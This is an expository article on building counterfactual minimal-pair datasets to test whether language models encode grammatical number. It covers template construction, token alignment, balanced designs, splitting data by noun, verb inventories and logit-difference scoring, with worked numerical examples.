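# Minimal-pair datasets for testing whether a language model encodes grammatical number

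## What a counterfactual minimal pair is and what "encodes" means

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two expressions that differ in only one respect. Researchers who study language models (programs that assign probabilities to the next word of a text) write hundreds or thousands of these pairs to find out what a model has learned about grammar and, more recently, where in the model that knowledge is located. Grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural, is a convenient property to start with because it has two values in English and linguists understand it well.

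"The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" form a counterfactual minimal pair for number. Both are grammatical ways to begin an English sentence, but the subject is singular in the first and plural in the second, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". A researcher can run a model on both and compare its internal activations, or copy some activations from one run into the other and see whether the predicted verb changes.

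### Number agreement

A third-person English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the head of its subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase describes, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is next to it. A noun like "cabinet", whose number is the opposite of the subject's, is called an attractor. Attractors sometimes lead both people and models to use the wrong verb form.

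Agreement tests structure because other words can separate a subject from its verb. If the two were always adjacent, a program could rely on memorised two-word sequences. But a subject can carry any number of modifiers, so no fixed-length window is always long enough, and a program that agrees with the most recent noun fails whenever that noun is an attractor. Ordinary text rarely tests for structure, however. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network on only the nouns before the verb, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number correctly in about 95% of their Wikipedia sentences. A high score on naturally occurring sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, so dataset builders include attractors deliberately.

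The attractor in the running example, "The author near the senators", rules out agreeing with the noun nearest the verb, but not every shortcut. The subject is also the first noun, so a model could pick the right verb by agreeing with the first noun. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) includes sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where that rule fails.

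### The parts of a transformer

Virtually all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the most common variant, which learns by predicting the next word from the words so far. Its units are tokens: whole words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z is the logit, then

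p(is) = exp(z_is) / Σ exp(z), summed over the whole vocabulary,

and for two candidate verbs the total cancels out:

log [p(is) / p(are)] = z_is − z_are.

The difference between two logits thus gives the model's preference between two verb forms, whatever it predicts about the rest of the vocabulary.

Between input and output, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for methods of locating properties inside models, uses the standard name for it, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from other positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The MLP's individual units are its neurons. An activation is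 the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position.

In "The authors near the senators", the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at "senators", the last position. That vector starts out representing "senators", which is plural in both halves of the pair and doesn't affect which verb is correct. The subject's number enters the model three tokens earlier, at "authors" (counting each word as one token). Only attention moves information between positions, so a head, or a chain of heads, must move information about the subject to "senators" before the model can choose the correct verb for both openings.

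Much of the older research used BERT, a transformer that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. The terms "layer", "activation" and "logit" have the same meanings for BERT, but information can also travel from later words to earlier ones.

### Two kinds of pair

Most datasets on agreement contain pairs of a different sort from the one above. A grammaticality pair sets a correct sentence against an incorrect twin, as in "The author is good" and "*The author are good", where the asterisk marks the error. Both kinds come out of the same four combinations:

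| Opening | continued with "is" | continued with "are" |
|---|---|---|
| The author near the senators | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| The authors near the senators | ungrammatical | grammatical |

Each row is a grammaticality pair. The counterfactual pair consists of the two openings, each with the verb that suits it.

A row is enough to test whether a model gives the correct verb more probability than the wrong one, but it is of little use for studying the model's internals. The two sentences in a row are identical up to the verb, so a left-to-right model computes the same activations for both until it processes the verb. By then it has already assigned the probabilities being tested. Any difference in activations from the verb onward could come from the verb's number, the grammatical error, or both.

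The two openings of a counterfactual pair produce different activations from the subject onwards. The words "near", "the" and "senators" are the same and in the same positions in both openings, so any difference in the activations there comes from the change of subject. A researcher can also copy an activation from one run into the other. The researcher runs the model on "The authors near the senators" (the source) and stores one activation, then runs it on "The author near the senators" (the base), replaces the corresponding activation with the stored one, and lets the model finish its computation. If "are" becomes more probable than "is", the stored activation carried something that determines which verb the model predicts. The stored value comes from an ordinary English sentence, but putting a plural value into an otherwise singular run may create a state that no real sentence produces.

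This is why Arora and colleagues built their benchmark from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of tests, rather than the larger BLiMP, whose pairs always include an ungrammatical sentence. In the example agreement items in *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020), the second noun changes along with the first: "The farmer near the clerks knows", "The farmers near the clerk know". An activation that tracked only the second noun's number would therefore distinguish these sentences just as well as one that tracked the subject's number. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the second noun constant. As a result, "senators" is an attractor only when the subject is singular, and a dataset needs a second pair, with "senator", to have an attractor when the subject is plural.

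Even then, "author" and "authors" differ in spelling, frequency, and the words that appear around them, as well as in number. Researchers cannot separate these differences with a single pair, so they use datasets.

### From flipped verbs to paired openings

Grammaticality pairs came before counterfactual pairs. Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probability a model gave the original verb with the probability it gave the same verb in the other number. Their models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that predate transformers. A large LSTM from Google, among the best language models of 2016, gave the wrong form a higher probability in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. The same paper includes an early experiment with phrases similar to counterfactual pairs. The researchers wrote sentence openings such as "The toy(s) of the boy(s)" in all four combinations of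 number and averaged the activations of a network trained to predict the verb's number. They found a unit that tracked the number of the first noun throughout the phrase.

Corpus sentences are hard to control, and difficult ones are scarce. Marvin and Linzen therefore generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, covering agreement and two other phenomena. Their LSTM scored 94% when the subject and verb were adjacent and 57% when a prepositional phrase separated them. Human participants scored 85% on the separated cases. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) expanded the method to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2, a transformer, scored 89.0%, compared with 90.9% for individual human judges. SyntaxGym (2020) organised its tests like psycholinguistics experiments, with several versions of each item and a prediction about how they should compare. *MultiBLiMP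 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) extended grammaticality pairs to 101 languages.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers and reports median BLiMP scores above 85% for every agreement category. The best model equalled or beat humans in 7 of 11 categories. How often models get English agreement right is now mostly settled. Researchers now want to know how models do it, and CausalGym's pairs, which were built for interventions, are part of that shift.

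### Three meanings of "encodes"

Researchers use "the model encodes number" to mean that the model predicts the right verb form, that an observer can read number from its activations, or that the model uses a particular part of its activations, which carries number, to predict the verb form. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The test compares the probabilities a model gives to two verbs. "Is" must be more probable than "are" after "The author near the senators", and "are" must be more probable than "is" after "The authors near the senators". A model whose predictions don't depend on the subject favours the same verb both times, because the rest of the opening is the same. It scores 50% if each opening counts separately, but 0% if a pair counts only when both answers are right. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) used joint criteria like this for most of their tests in *A Systematic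 Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, partly to keep word frequency from deciding the result.

The claim also applies only to the words tested. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticises template tests because they use only a handful of verbs and so cannot show that a model conjugates verbs in general. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) tested BERT on grammatical but meaningless sentences and found that, when an attractor was present, BERT's success depended on which words filled the slots. BERT may therefore get some normal sentences right partly because of their vocabulary. For example, in Linzen and colleagues' sentence "People from the capital often eat pizza", a model could identify the subject from meaning alone, because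 capitals do not eat.

Researchers usually test whether number can be read from a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts singular or plural from them, and scoring it on sentences held out from training. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that, at every layer of BERT, a linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural.

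That result is harder to interpret, because a powerful enough probe may learn the property by itself instead of finding it in the model. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives a more basic reason for caution, which is that in a deterministic model the input constrains every later activation, so activations contain no information that the input lacked. The word "authors" is plural, and we would expect a vector computed from it to reflect this somehow. A successful simple probe also shows that number is in an accessible form at the layer and position it reads.

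The claim that a model **uses number to choose the verb** is causal, so testing it requires an intervention that changes the part of the activation carrying number, leaves the rest as it was, and checks what happens to the verb. An invented example shows why probing can't replace this test. Suppose the activation at the last word contains two values, both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the rest of the network sets the logit difference z_are − z_is to twice the second value. A probe that reads the first value always identifies the subject's number correctly. But on a singular sentence, changing the first value from −1 to +1 leaves the logit difference at −2, while changing the second raises it to +2 and turns "is" into "are". Lasri and colleagues call the first kind of encoding spurious and the second functional.

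Real networks show the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can carry linguistic properties that the model's task does not require. In an experiment unrelated to number, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials that a model had answered incorrectly, and trained a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream. In one setting the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times chance. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared models and found that how well linear probes recovered syntax from a model did not predict its scores on BLiMP-style pairs.

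Lasri and colleagues argue that correct behaviour implies that the model uses number, provided that nothing except number information can solve the task. That seems right, but the proviso is hard to meet because vocabulary can also contribute. Even when it is met, correct behaviour shows only that the model uses number somewhere, in some form. Interpretability researchers want to know which layer, position or direction is involved. A model can also use number and still get the verb wrong, for example by relying on the number of the wrong noun.

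A model can only use information it contains, so Lasri and colleagues treat readability as necessary but not sufficient for use. A failed probe is still only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

"Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number" tests whether BERT uses an encoding of number by removing it. The paper trains a linear probe for number, deletes the direction the probe finds from BERT's activations, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover number. From the effect on agreement, it concludes that BERT does rely on a linear encoding. The interventions also indicated that BERT uses separate parts of the activation for nouns and verbs. A probe alone would have been misleading here, because one trained on nouns and verbs together read number almost perfectly, as it would if they shared an encoding.

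Removal tests only whether performance falls, and many kinds of damage can lower performance. Exchanging activations between the two halves of a counterfactual pair tests a narrower prediction, that the model will switch from "is" to "are" on a particular sentence, which is less likely to happen by accident. The result can still be trivial. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position of the last layer will always produce the source sentence's verb, because the logits depend on nothing else. The exchange therefore has to involve a part small enough that it could have failed to change the verb. This kind of evidence is still the scarcest of the three, and Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19% of the studies they reviewed.

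## Writing the English sentence pairs

To build a dataset of counterfactual pairs, a researcher chooses the one thing that will change and keeps everything else fixed. The researcher then divides the sentence into slots, fills them with words, removes combinations that read oddly, aligns the two sentences position by position, and sets some pairs aside for testing. A program usually writes the sentences, so one careless choice can spoil hundreds of pairs. CausalGym is a useful example because it describes the steps and a later study has reused its templates.

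### From a test suite to a template

For subject-verb agreement, only the subject's number changes between the two openings, and the verb counts as the expected answer.

Arora and colleagues started from SyntaxGym, where each test suite covers one construction and the versions of an item are its conditions. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, one item has these four:

- The author near the senators is good.
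- *The author near the senators are good.
- *The authors near the senator is good.
- The authors near the senator are good.

Arora and colleagues kept the two grammatical conditions and cut each sentence off before the verb, which the model should predict. They gave both openings the same second noun, so that only the subject differs.

A SyntaxGym suite has fewer than 50 items, too few for Arora and colleagues, who needed hundreds of examples to train their methods and more to test them. Every item in a suite has the same sequence of parts (article, subject, preposition, article, second noun, verb), so they made new sentences by swapping matching parts between items. Three items with different subjects, prepositions and second nouns yield 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentence openings this way.

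Nobody has read most of the resulting sentences. Arora and colleagues went through the slots by hand and removed options that would have made the grammar questionable. Removing a word from a slot removes every sentence that contains it, but this is a small loss when the remaining words can still combine freely. Prepositions such as "with" are likely candidates for removal, because some speakers treat "the author with the senators" as a group and use a plural verb. So are nouns such as "majority", which allow a singular or plural verb. Combinations that repeat a noun, such as "the author near the authors", should also go.

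Choosing the vocabulary well prevents most of these problems. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) adapts CausalGym's templates to study how agreement develops during training. Its 16 subjects are all human roles, such as "guard" and "architect", and its six prepositions all describe location, such as "behind" and "across from". Any person can stand behind any other, so almost every combination makes sense.

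To generate a pair, CausalGym's program draws a singular subject for one sentence and a plural subject for the other. For each remaining slot, it draws one word and uses it in both sentences. The procedure, as the paper describes it, doesn't guarantee that the two subjects are forms of the same noun. "The author near the senators" could be paired with "The guards near the senators", and the sentences would then differ in occupation as well as number. The paper's agreement examples do use the same noun ("The guard/guards behind the managers"), but anyone who copies the method should draw the noun first and then inflect it. Yao and colleagues always use two forms of the same noun.

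The conversion worked for 28 tasks, and Arora and colleagues added one on gender, for a total of 29. Three test subject-verb number agreement, and the rest cover other phenomena, such as reflexive pronouns. For each task, they sampled 200 distinct pairs and used each pair twice, swapping the base and the source the second time, to make 400 training examples. In half of these, the intervention should turn "is" into "are", and in the other half it should do the reverse, so the two answers are exactly balanced. They made 100 test examples from another 50 pairs in the same way.

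### Lining up the two sentences

Before copying an activation from one run to the other, a researcher has to know which token positions correspond. This is easy when every word is one token, but a tokenizer may encode a singular noun as one token and its plural as two. The plural opening is then one token longer, and its third token is the end of the noun, while the third token of the singular opening is "near".

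CausalGym stores each sentence as a list of spans, one per slot, and matches spans by their position in the list, regardless of how many tokens they contain. Arora and colleagues compare activations at the last token of each span, which is the first position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole word.

Even with matched spans, if the plural takes an extra token, every later word is one position further along in the plural sentence. Activations depend on position, so a difference at "senators" could come from length rather than number. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using only nouns that are single tokens in both singular and plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, went further and gave all the sentences in a set the same number of tokens. This made their computations faster, though they note that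 it kept them from studying mechanisms shared by sentences of different lengths.

The single-token rule still leaves many English nouns to choose from. Solinsky and Pakhomov found 1,700 nouns with single-token singular and plural forms in the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of openly released models that researchers often use for such work. Comparing one pair with another still requires slots, because "near" and "to the side of" put the second noun in different positions.

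### A ladder of constructions

A model can solve one construction in a way that fails on others, so most studies use several. The examples in the table's first four rows come from Yao and colleagues' templates. The fifth is based on an example in *RelP* (2025), which presents a method for finding the parts of a model responsible for a task.

| Construction | Pair of openings | Expected verbs | What it adds |
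|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subject | The guard / The guards | is / are | a baseline with nothing between subject and verb |
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors / The guards near the doctors | is / are | distance and a second noun |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor / The guards that liked the doctor | is / are | a second verb |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked / The guards that the doctor liked | is / are | a second noun with its own verb |
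| Verb inside the relative clause | The athlete that the manager / The athlete that the managers | likes / like | a subject that is not the first noun |

In the simple construction, the model predicts the verb at the subject's position, so it doesn't have to move number information from one position to another. This makes it hard to tell an activation that marks "this noun is plural" from one that marks "a plural verb comes next". The construction also gives few examples; Yao and colleagues' 16 nouns make 32 pairs, counting both directions of the swap.

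A prepositional phrase separates the two positions, so the model has to carry the subject's number past a second noun.

In the present tense, the embedded verb of a subject relative clause agrees with the main subject, as in "The guard that likes the doctor" and "The guards that like the doctor". The pair then differs in two words, and the model could copy the number of the embedded verb without keeping track of the subject. CausalGym and Yao et al. both use past-tense verbs such as "hated" and "liked", which have one form for both numbers. Object relatives don't have this problem, because the embedded verb agrees with the second noun, which is the same in both sentences. They test for a different shortcut, because a model that makes the main verb agree with the most recent subject will choose the wrong form whenever the two subjects differ in number.

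A model can solve all four of these constructions by making the verb agree with the first noun. That doesn't work for the last construction, because the subject of "likes" is "manager" and "athlete" is the potential attractor, so the slot that changes moves to the second noun. Marvin and Linzen's sentences with a reported statement serve the same purpose and cover all four combinations of number.

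Models seem to treat some of these constructions differently. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) traced the features involved in agreement. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations, found by a tool called a sparse autoencoder without the use of labels. The sets of features for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause overlapped by more than 85%. Agreement inside a relative clause, where the subject is next to its verb, had the same structure as the simple construction. On this evidence, whether words separate the subject from its verb matters more than what kind of phrase those words form, so a builder with limited time should include at least one construction with intervening words and one without.

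Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M, a very small model, that strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the last word of sentences with a relative clause. But when they ran the model without intervening, the feature's values followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause rather than that of the subject. Another feature affected plural verbs only when other words stood between the subject and the verb. A dataset with only one construction could have missed both facts.

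Small additions to a template can matter as much as a new construction. Yao and colleagues used only prepositional-phrase sentences to identify a circuit, a small set of components that they believe carries number to the verb. They then copied the circuit's activations from the source run and measured how far the model's verb preference moved towards its preference on the source sentence. It moved 83% of the way on the original template, and between 81% and 88% when they inserted adjectives or put a phrase such as "At the office" at the front. When they placed an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", it moved only 42% of the way. They suggest that part of the circuit may work only directly after a noun phrase. Every sentence in the original template ends in a noun, so testing on that template alone could not have revealed this limit.

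### Crossing the subject's number with the second noun's

Holding the second noun constant within a pair makes the pair minimal, but its number still has to vary across the dataset. The standard solution is to write all four combinations:

| | Second noun singular | Second noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject singular** | The author near the senator (is) | The author near the senators (is) |
| **Subject plural** | The authors near the senator (are) | The authors near the senators (are) |

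The two openings in each column form a counterfactual pair, differing only in the subject's number. The second noun is an attractor in the top right and bottom left cells. In the other two cells, it has the same number as the subject and may make the task easier. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of agreement in LSTMs, calls such nouns "helpful nouns" for this reason. The two openings in each row form a control pair, because changing "senator" to "senators" should not change the verb.

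The benefit shows up when a researcher averages activations. Let s be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let a be the same for the second noun. The average activation at the last word in each cell is then

h = c + s·u + a·v + s·a·w

where c is the overall average, u is the effect of the subject's number, v is the effect of the second noun's number, and w is the effect of the two numbers matching. This formula fits any four averages exactly, so it assumes nothing about the model. Now subtract the average for singular subjects from the average for plural subjects:

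- With all four cells in equal numbers, the result is 2u.
- With only SyntaxGym's two original grammatical conditions, where a is always the opposite of s, it is 2(u − v).
- With only plural second nouns, it is 2(u + w).

The balanced design isolates the subject's number. SyntaxGym's original conditions confound it with the second noun's number, and a dataset whose second nouns are all plural confounds it with whether the two nouns match. The second confound is easy to miss because every pair in such a dataset is still minimal. Yao and colleagues use both singular and plural second nouns in their prepositional-phrase sentences but only singular ones in their relative clauses, where only plural subjects therefore appear with an attractor.

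Reporting accuracy separately for each of the four cells distinguishes models that have the same overall score. A model that always agrees with the nearest noun is right in the two matching cells and wrong in the other two, so it scores 50% overall. A model that always prefers "is" also scores 50%, but it gets the top row right and the bottom row wrong. Separate scores also show where a more accurate model fails. Yao and colleagues' larger model, Pythia-1B, was right on 94.8% of the prepositional-phrase pairs at the end of training, and its errors came from sentences where the two nouns differed in number.

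### Sample size and splitting by noun

Templates produce large numbers quickly. With 20 subject nouns, 20 second nouns in two numbers and 5 prepositions, the count is

20 × 20 × 2 × 5 = 4,000 pairs,

or 8,000 openings, with 2,000 in each cell. But the whole dataset contains only 45 different words, counting "author" and "authors" as one and leaving out "the". Each subject noun appears in 200 pairs.

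If a researcher shuffles the pairs, trains a probe on 80% of them and tests it on the other 20%, no test pair appears in the training set, but each subject noun appears there about 160 times. A smaller training set barely helps. With 200 training pairs drawn at random, the chance that a particular subject noun appears in none of them is about 0.95²⁰⁰, or 1 in 28,500.

The leak is most serious at the subject itself. A left-to-right model has processed only "The" and the noun there, so the 8,000 openings produce just 40 different activations, one for each singular and plural form. Every activation in a random test set therefore also appears in the training set. In Pythia-70M an activation is a list of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 40 points in a space that large. The probe would probably still score 100% on the test set if the researcher assigned "singular"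 and "plural" to the 40 forms at random. Activations vary more later in the sentence, but they can still carry information about which noun was the subject.

CausalGym's split has this weakness. Arora and colleagues drew a new pair whenever a test sentence had already appeared in training, which prevents repeated sentences but allows repeated nouns.

The remedy is to divide the nouns before generating any sentences. With 14 nouns of each kind for training and 6 for testing, the same templates give

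14 × 14 × 2 × 5 = 1,960 training pairs and 6 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 360 test pairs.

The researcher has to discard the other 1,680 pairs because they combine a training noun with a test noun. If the same nouns appear in both slots, each noun must stay on the same side of the split in both. Repeating the procedure with different groups of nouns shows whether the result depends on which six the researcher held back.

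Yao and colleagues trained and evaluated on separate pairs with the same 16 subjects, then ran a further test with 13 new ones, including "lawyer" and "painter". The circuit's effect was 82%, against 83% with the original nouns, so reusing the subjects had not noticeably distorted the first result. However, all 13 new nouns were human roles, and splitting by noun can't reveal a dependence on a property that all the nouns share. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, found a feature in Pythia-70M that seemed to mark plural nouns but responded specifically to human ones, such as "children". Training on nouns for people and testing on nouns for objects would reveal such a dependence. Yao and colleagues' circuit passed a test of this kind, with an effect of 82% on 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, whose subjects include "walls", "symptoms" and "origins".

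Repeated nouns also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If each noun appears in m pairs and the results for pairs with the same noun have a correlation of ρ, then n pairs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 4,000, m = 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1, that comes to 191. Using 50 prepositions instead of 5 would raise the number of pairs to 40,000 but the effective number only to 199. Doubling the subject nouns to 40 would raise it to 383. New nouns are therefore worth much more than new combinations of old ones, and error bars should come from resampling nouns, not pairs.

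In practice, the datasets are small. Yao and colleagues could have generated 3,072 prepositional-phrase pairs from their vocabulary, but they used only 400 for training and 192 for evaluation.

### Templates or a language model

Templates give the builder nearly complete control. The program changes one word and copies the rest, and the builder can check the vocabulary by reading a few dozen words. But a single mistake can affect many pairs. In the 4,000-pair dataset, one bad preposition affects 800. The sentences are also monotonous, repeatedly describing people standing near other people.

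A language model can supply more variety. Solinsky and Pakhomov used ChatGPT and manual editing to write 200 pairs with longer relative clauses containing adverbs, adjectives and other material. The errors in such a set are likely to be scattered, so someone has to read every pair. If the language model writes only one sentence of each pair and a program changes the subject's number to make the other, the two won't have unintended differences in wording. A person still has to judge whether both sentences are grammatical and natural.

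For their Wikipedia test, Yao and colleagues changed the subject's number in real sentences by hand, and some of the resulting pairs are less minimal than they look. "The affairs of the CWGC are" became "The affair of the CWGC is", which changes the meaning of the noun. Another original sentence has the subject "The method and timing of mowing" with the verb "is", although two nouns joined by "and" normally take "are".

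Generating sentence pairs yields many more of them than writing each one by hand. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian benchmark, has 493 pairs that linguists constructed and about twelve times as many (5,942) that were generated semi-automatically and validated with human judges. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) generated 1,000 pairs per test suite in Basque, Hindi and Swahili from hand-built vocabularies of about 300 words per language. Native speakers judged five pairs from each suite, and the suite passed if most of them chose the intended sentence in at least four. A check like this catches a broken template but not occasional errors. If 10% of a suite's pairs were bad and the judges recognised every bad one, the suite would still pass 92% of the time.

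Published datasets contain enough errors to matter. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reanalysed human judgments of 348 template-generated pairs from BLiMP. In 19 of them (5.5%), at most half of the judges chose the intended correct sentence. The figure was 6.6% for a Quebec French benchmark. These figures cover many grammatical phenomena, and disagreement can come from dialect as well as from mistakes, so they are only a rough guide to the error rate of a simple agreement template. In one disputed French pair that does concern number, the subject means "the majority of Pierre's friends", and the judges split evenly between the singular and plural verb.

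Tang and Qu also tested whether language models could replace the human judges. None of their seven model-based checks flagged the "majority" pair. When the models had to choose the better sentence in each BLiMP pair, they caught between 9% and 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. The main model-based filter also rejected some pairs that people accepted, and these were 18.9 percentage points harder for the ten language models under evaluation than the accepted pairs it kept. Tang and Qu worked with grammaticality pairs, but filtering counterfactual pairs with a language model carries a similar risk. The filter may remove sentences on which the model under study fails, which would make that model's handling of number look more reliable than it is.

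## Choosing the verb forms and scoring the model's preference

Besides writing sentence openings, a researcher has to decide which verb forms count as singular and plural answers, and how to turn the model's probabilities for them into one number. CausalGym gives each opening one expected next token, "is" or "are", and this is still common. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which presents a method for finding circuits, scores agreement as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" after openings such as "The author". Using one verb pair takes little compute and makes the score easy to interpret, but the result may hold only for that verb.

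### What one verb pair leaves open

"Is" and "are" mark more than number. In "The author is writing", "is" begins the present progressive, and in "The author has written", "has" begins the perfect. Solinsky and Pakhomov decided against using a single pair of verb forms because they feared mistaking the parts of the model that select tense or aspect for the parts that select number.

Subtracting one logit from the other partly solves this problem, because anything that raises the logits of "is" and "are" by the same amount cancels out. But a component might raise "is" without changing "are" for a reason specific to the verb "be". A researcher who looks only at "be" can't distinguish this from a component that carries number. If a component does carry number, changing it should also shift the balance between "has" and "have" and between "knows" and "know".

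Verbs also differ in which form is more common. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, counted verb forms in the Pile, the training data for the Pythia models. "Is" occurs 2.5 times as often as "are". For the 15 other verbs they studied, the plural form is between 2 ("stimulate") and 22 ("understand") times as common as the singular. This is to be expected, since plural forms such as "understand" are also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you".

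These frequencies affect which verb form models prefer. Michaelov and Arnett followed small Pythia models through training and found that, early on, the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. With the other verbs, they preferred the plural form. A researcher who tested only "be" early in training would conclude that models master singular subjects first, and one who tested only "know" would conclude the opposite.

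### How tokenisation interferes

Verb forms, like nouns, can take more than one token. Solinsky and Pakhomov give the example of "uphold", which is one token in Pythia's vocabulary, while "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". The probability of "upholds" is therefore

P(upholds) = P(up) × P(holds | up),

and the researcher has to run the model again, with "up" added to the sentence, to get the second factor. Using P(up) alone would be wrong, because "up" can begin many other continuations.

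The extra run is practical for a few verbs, and Michaelov and Arnett scored two-token verbs by adding the log probabilities of the tokens. They also tried averaging the log probabilities, as some researchers do to avoid penalizing longer words. After the early stages of training, the average was always higher for the two-token singular than for the one-token plural, even after plural subjects.

Suppose, for example, that after a plural subject the model gives "admire" a probability of 0.001, gives the first token of "admires" 0.0002, and gives the second token 0.9 once it has the first. The log probabilities are −6.9 for "admire" and −8.5 − 0.1 = −8.6 for "admires", so the sum correctly favours "admire". The average for "admires" is −4.3, so averaging favours "admires" even though it is less than a fifth as likely. Splitting the word raises its average because the second token is nearly certain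 once the first is there.

Capital letters and spaces also cause problems. Pythia's vocabulary has six versions of "is", which differ in capitalisation and whether a space comes first, but almost no other verb form has all six. For instance, "SAY" splits into the tokens "SA" and "Y".

Some tokens are also ambiguous between verb and noun. After "The city", the word "houses" could be a singular verb ("The city houses ten thousand people") or a plural noun ("The city houses are smaller"). The model gives one probability that covers both, so some of its apparent preference for a singular verb may be a prediction of a plural noun. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* gives an example in which the ambiguity makes a model look worse. "The officer" can continue with "experiences joy" or with "experience is overwhelming", and a scorer would count the probability of "experience"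 as a grammatical error. The paper considers the ambiguity harmless when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb. That seems too optimistic for prepositional phrases, which end in a noun, so "The author near the city" can also continue with "houses" as a noun or a verb.

### An inventory of 367 verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov wanted hundreds of verbs, so they needed filters that a program could apply. They removed every verb whose singular or plural form was more than one token, and kept only lowercase tokens that begin with a space, the most common kind. To remove ambiguous words, they ran an automatic parser on 100,000 sentences and kept the words it labelled as verbs more than 75% of the time. The filters left 367 verb pairs.

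With the filters, the score takes much less compute, because one run of the model gives the probabilities of all 734 forms. But the filters also remove most rare verbs, because tokenizers tend to keep only common words whole, and models make the most mistakes on rare verbs. The 75% threshold also allows a verb form to be a noun up to a quarter of the time, and a noun reading could be more likely than that in a particular sentence. A researcher can reduce this risk by checking which words get the highest probabilities after a sample of the actual openings.

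The filters also depend on the tokenizer. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* started from 3,562 verbs and kept those with both forms in the model's vocabulary, which left 980 for one version of BERT and 1,265 for GPT-2. The paper says its results are therefore not comparable between models. A fair comparison requires using only the verbs that pass the filters for every model.

Someone should also read the verb list. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* prints part of its list, which includes the non-verbs "the", "safety" and "growth". The vocabulary filter may have removed some of these, but anyone who reuses the list should check whether any remain.

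### From probabilities to a score

For an opening x and a verb v, write the logit difference, which equals the log of the probability ratio, as

L(v, x) = ln [P(singular form | x) / P(plural form | x)].

It is positive when the model prefers the singular form. With n verbs, the mean log ratio is the average of the n logit differences:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ L(v, x).

The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the singular forms, do the same for the plural forms, and take the log of the ratio between the two totals. The two methods can give quite different pictures. Suppose that after a singular subject a model gives these probabilities:

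P(is) = 0.20, P(are) = 0.05, P(has) = 0.02, P(have) = 0.04.

The totals are 0.22 for the singular and 0.09 for the plural, so the log ratio of the sums is ln(0.22/0.09) = 0.89, a clear preference for the singular. The logit differences average 0.35, but they are 1.39 for "is/are" and −0.69 for "has/have", so the model prefers the wrong form of one verb. Summing hides this error because "be" has four times as much probability as "have" and makes up most of both totals.

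The error may not mean that the model ignores the subject. To find out, we need the other half of the counterfactual pair. Suppose that after the plural subject the probabilities are 0.08 for "is", 0.16 for "are", 0.005 for "has" and 0.08 for "have":

| Verb pair | Singular subject | Plural subject | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| is / are | 1.39 | −0.69 | 2.08 |
| has / have | −0.69 | −2.77 | 2.08 |

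Changing the subject moves both verbs by the same amount. The model chooses "have" after the singular subject because it leans towards "have" in general, and the subject's number is not enough to overcome this. In symbols, if b is the model's lean towards the singular form of a verb and d is the effect of the subject's number, then

L(singular subject) = b + d and L(plural subject) = b − d.

Half the difference between the two gives d, and half their sum gives b. The model gets both members of the pair right only if d is larger than the absolute value of b. Here d is 1.04 for both verbs, while b is 0.35 for "be" and −1.73 for "have".

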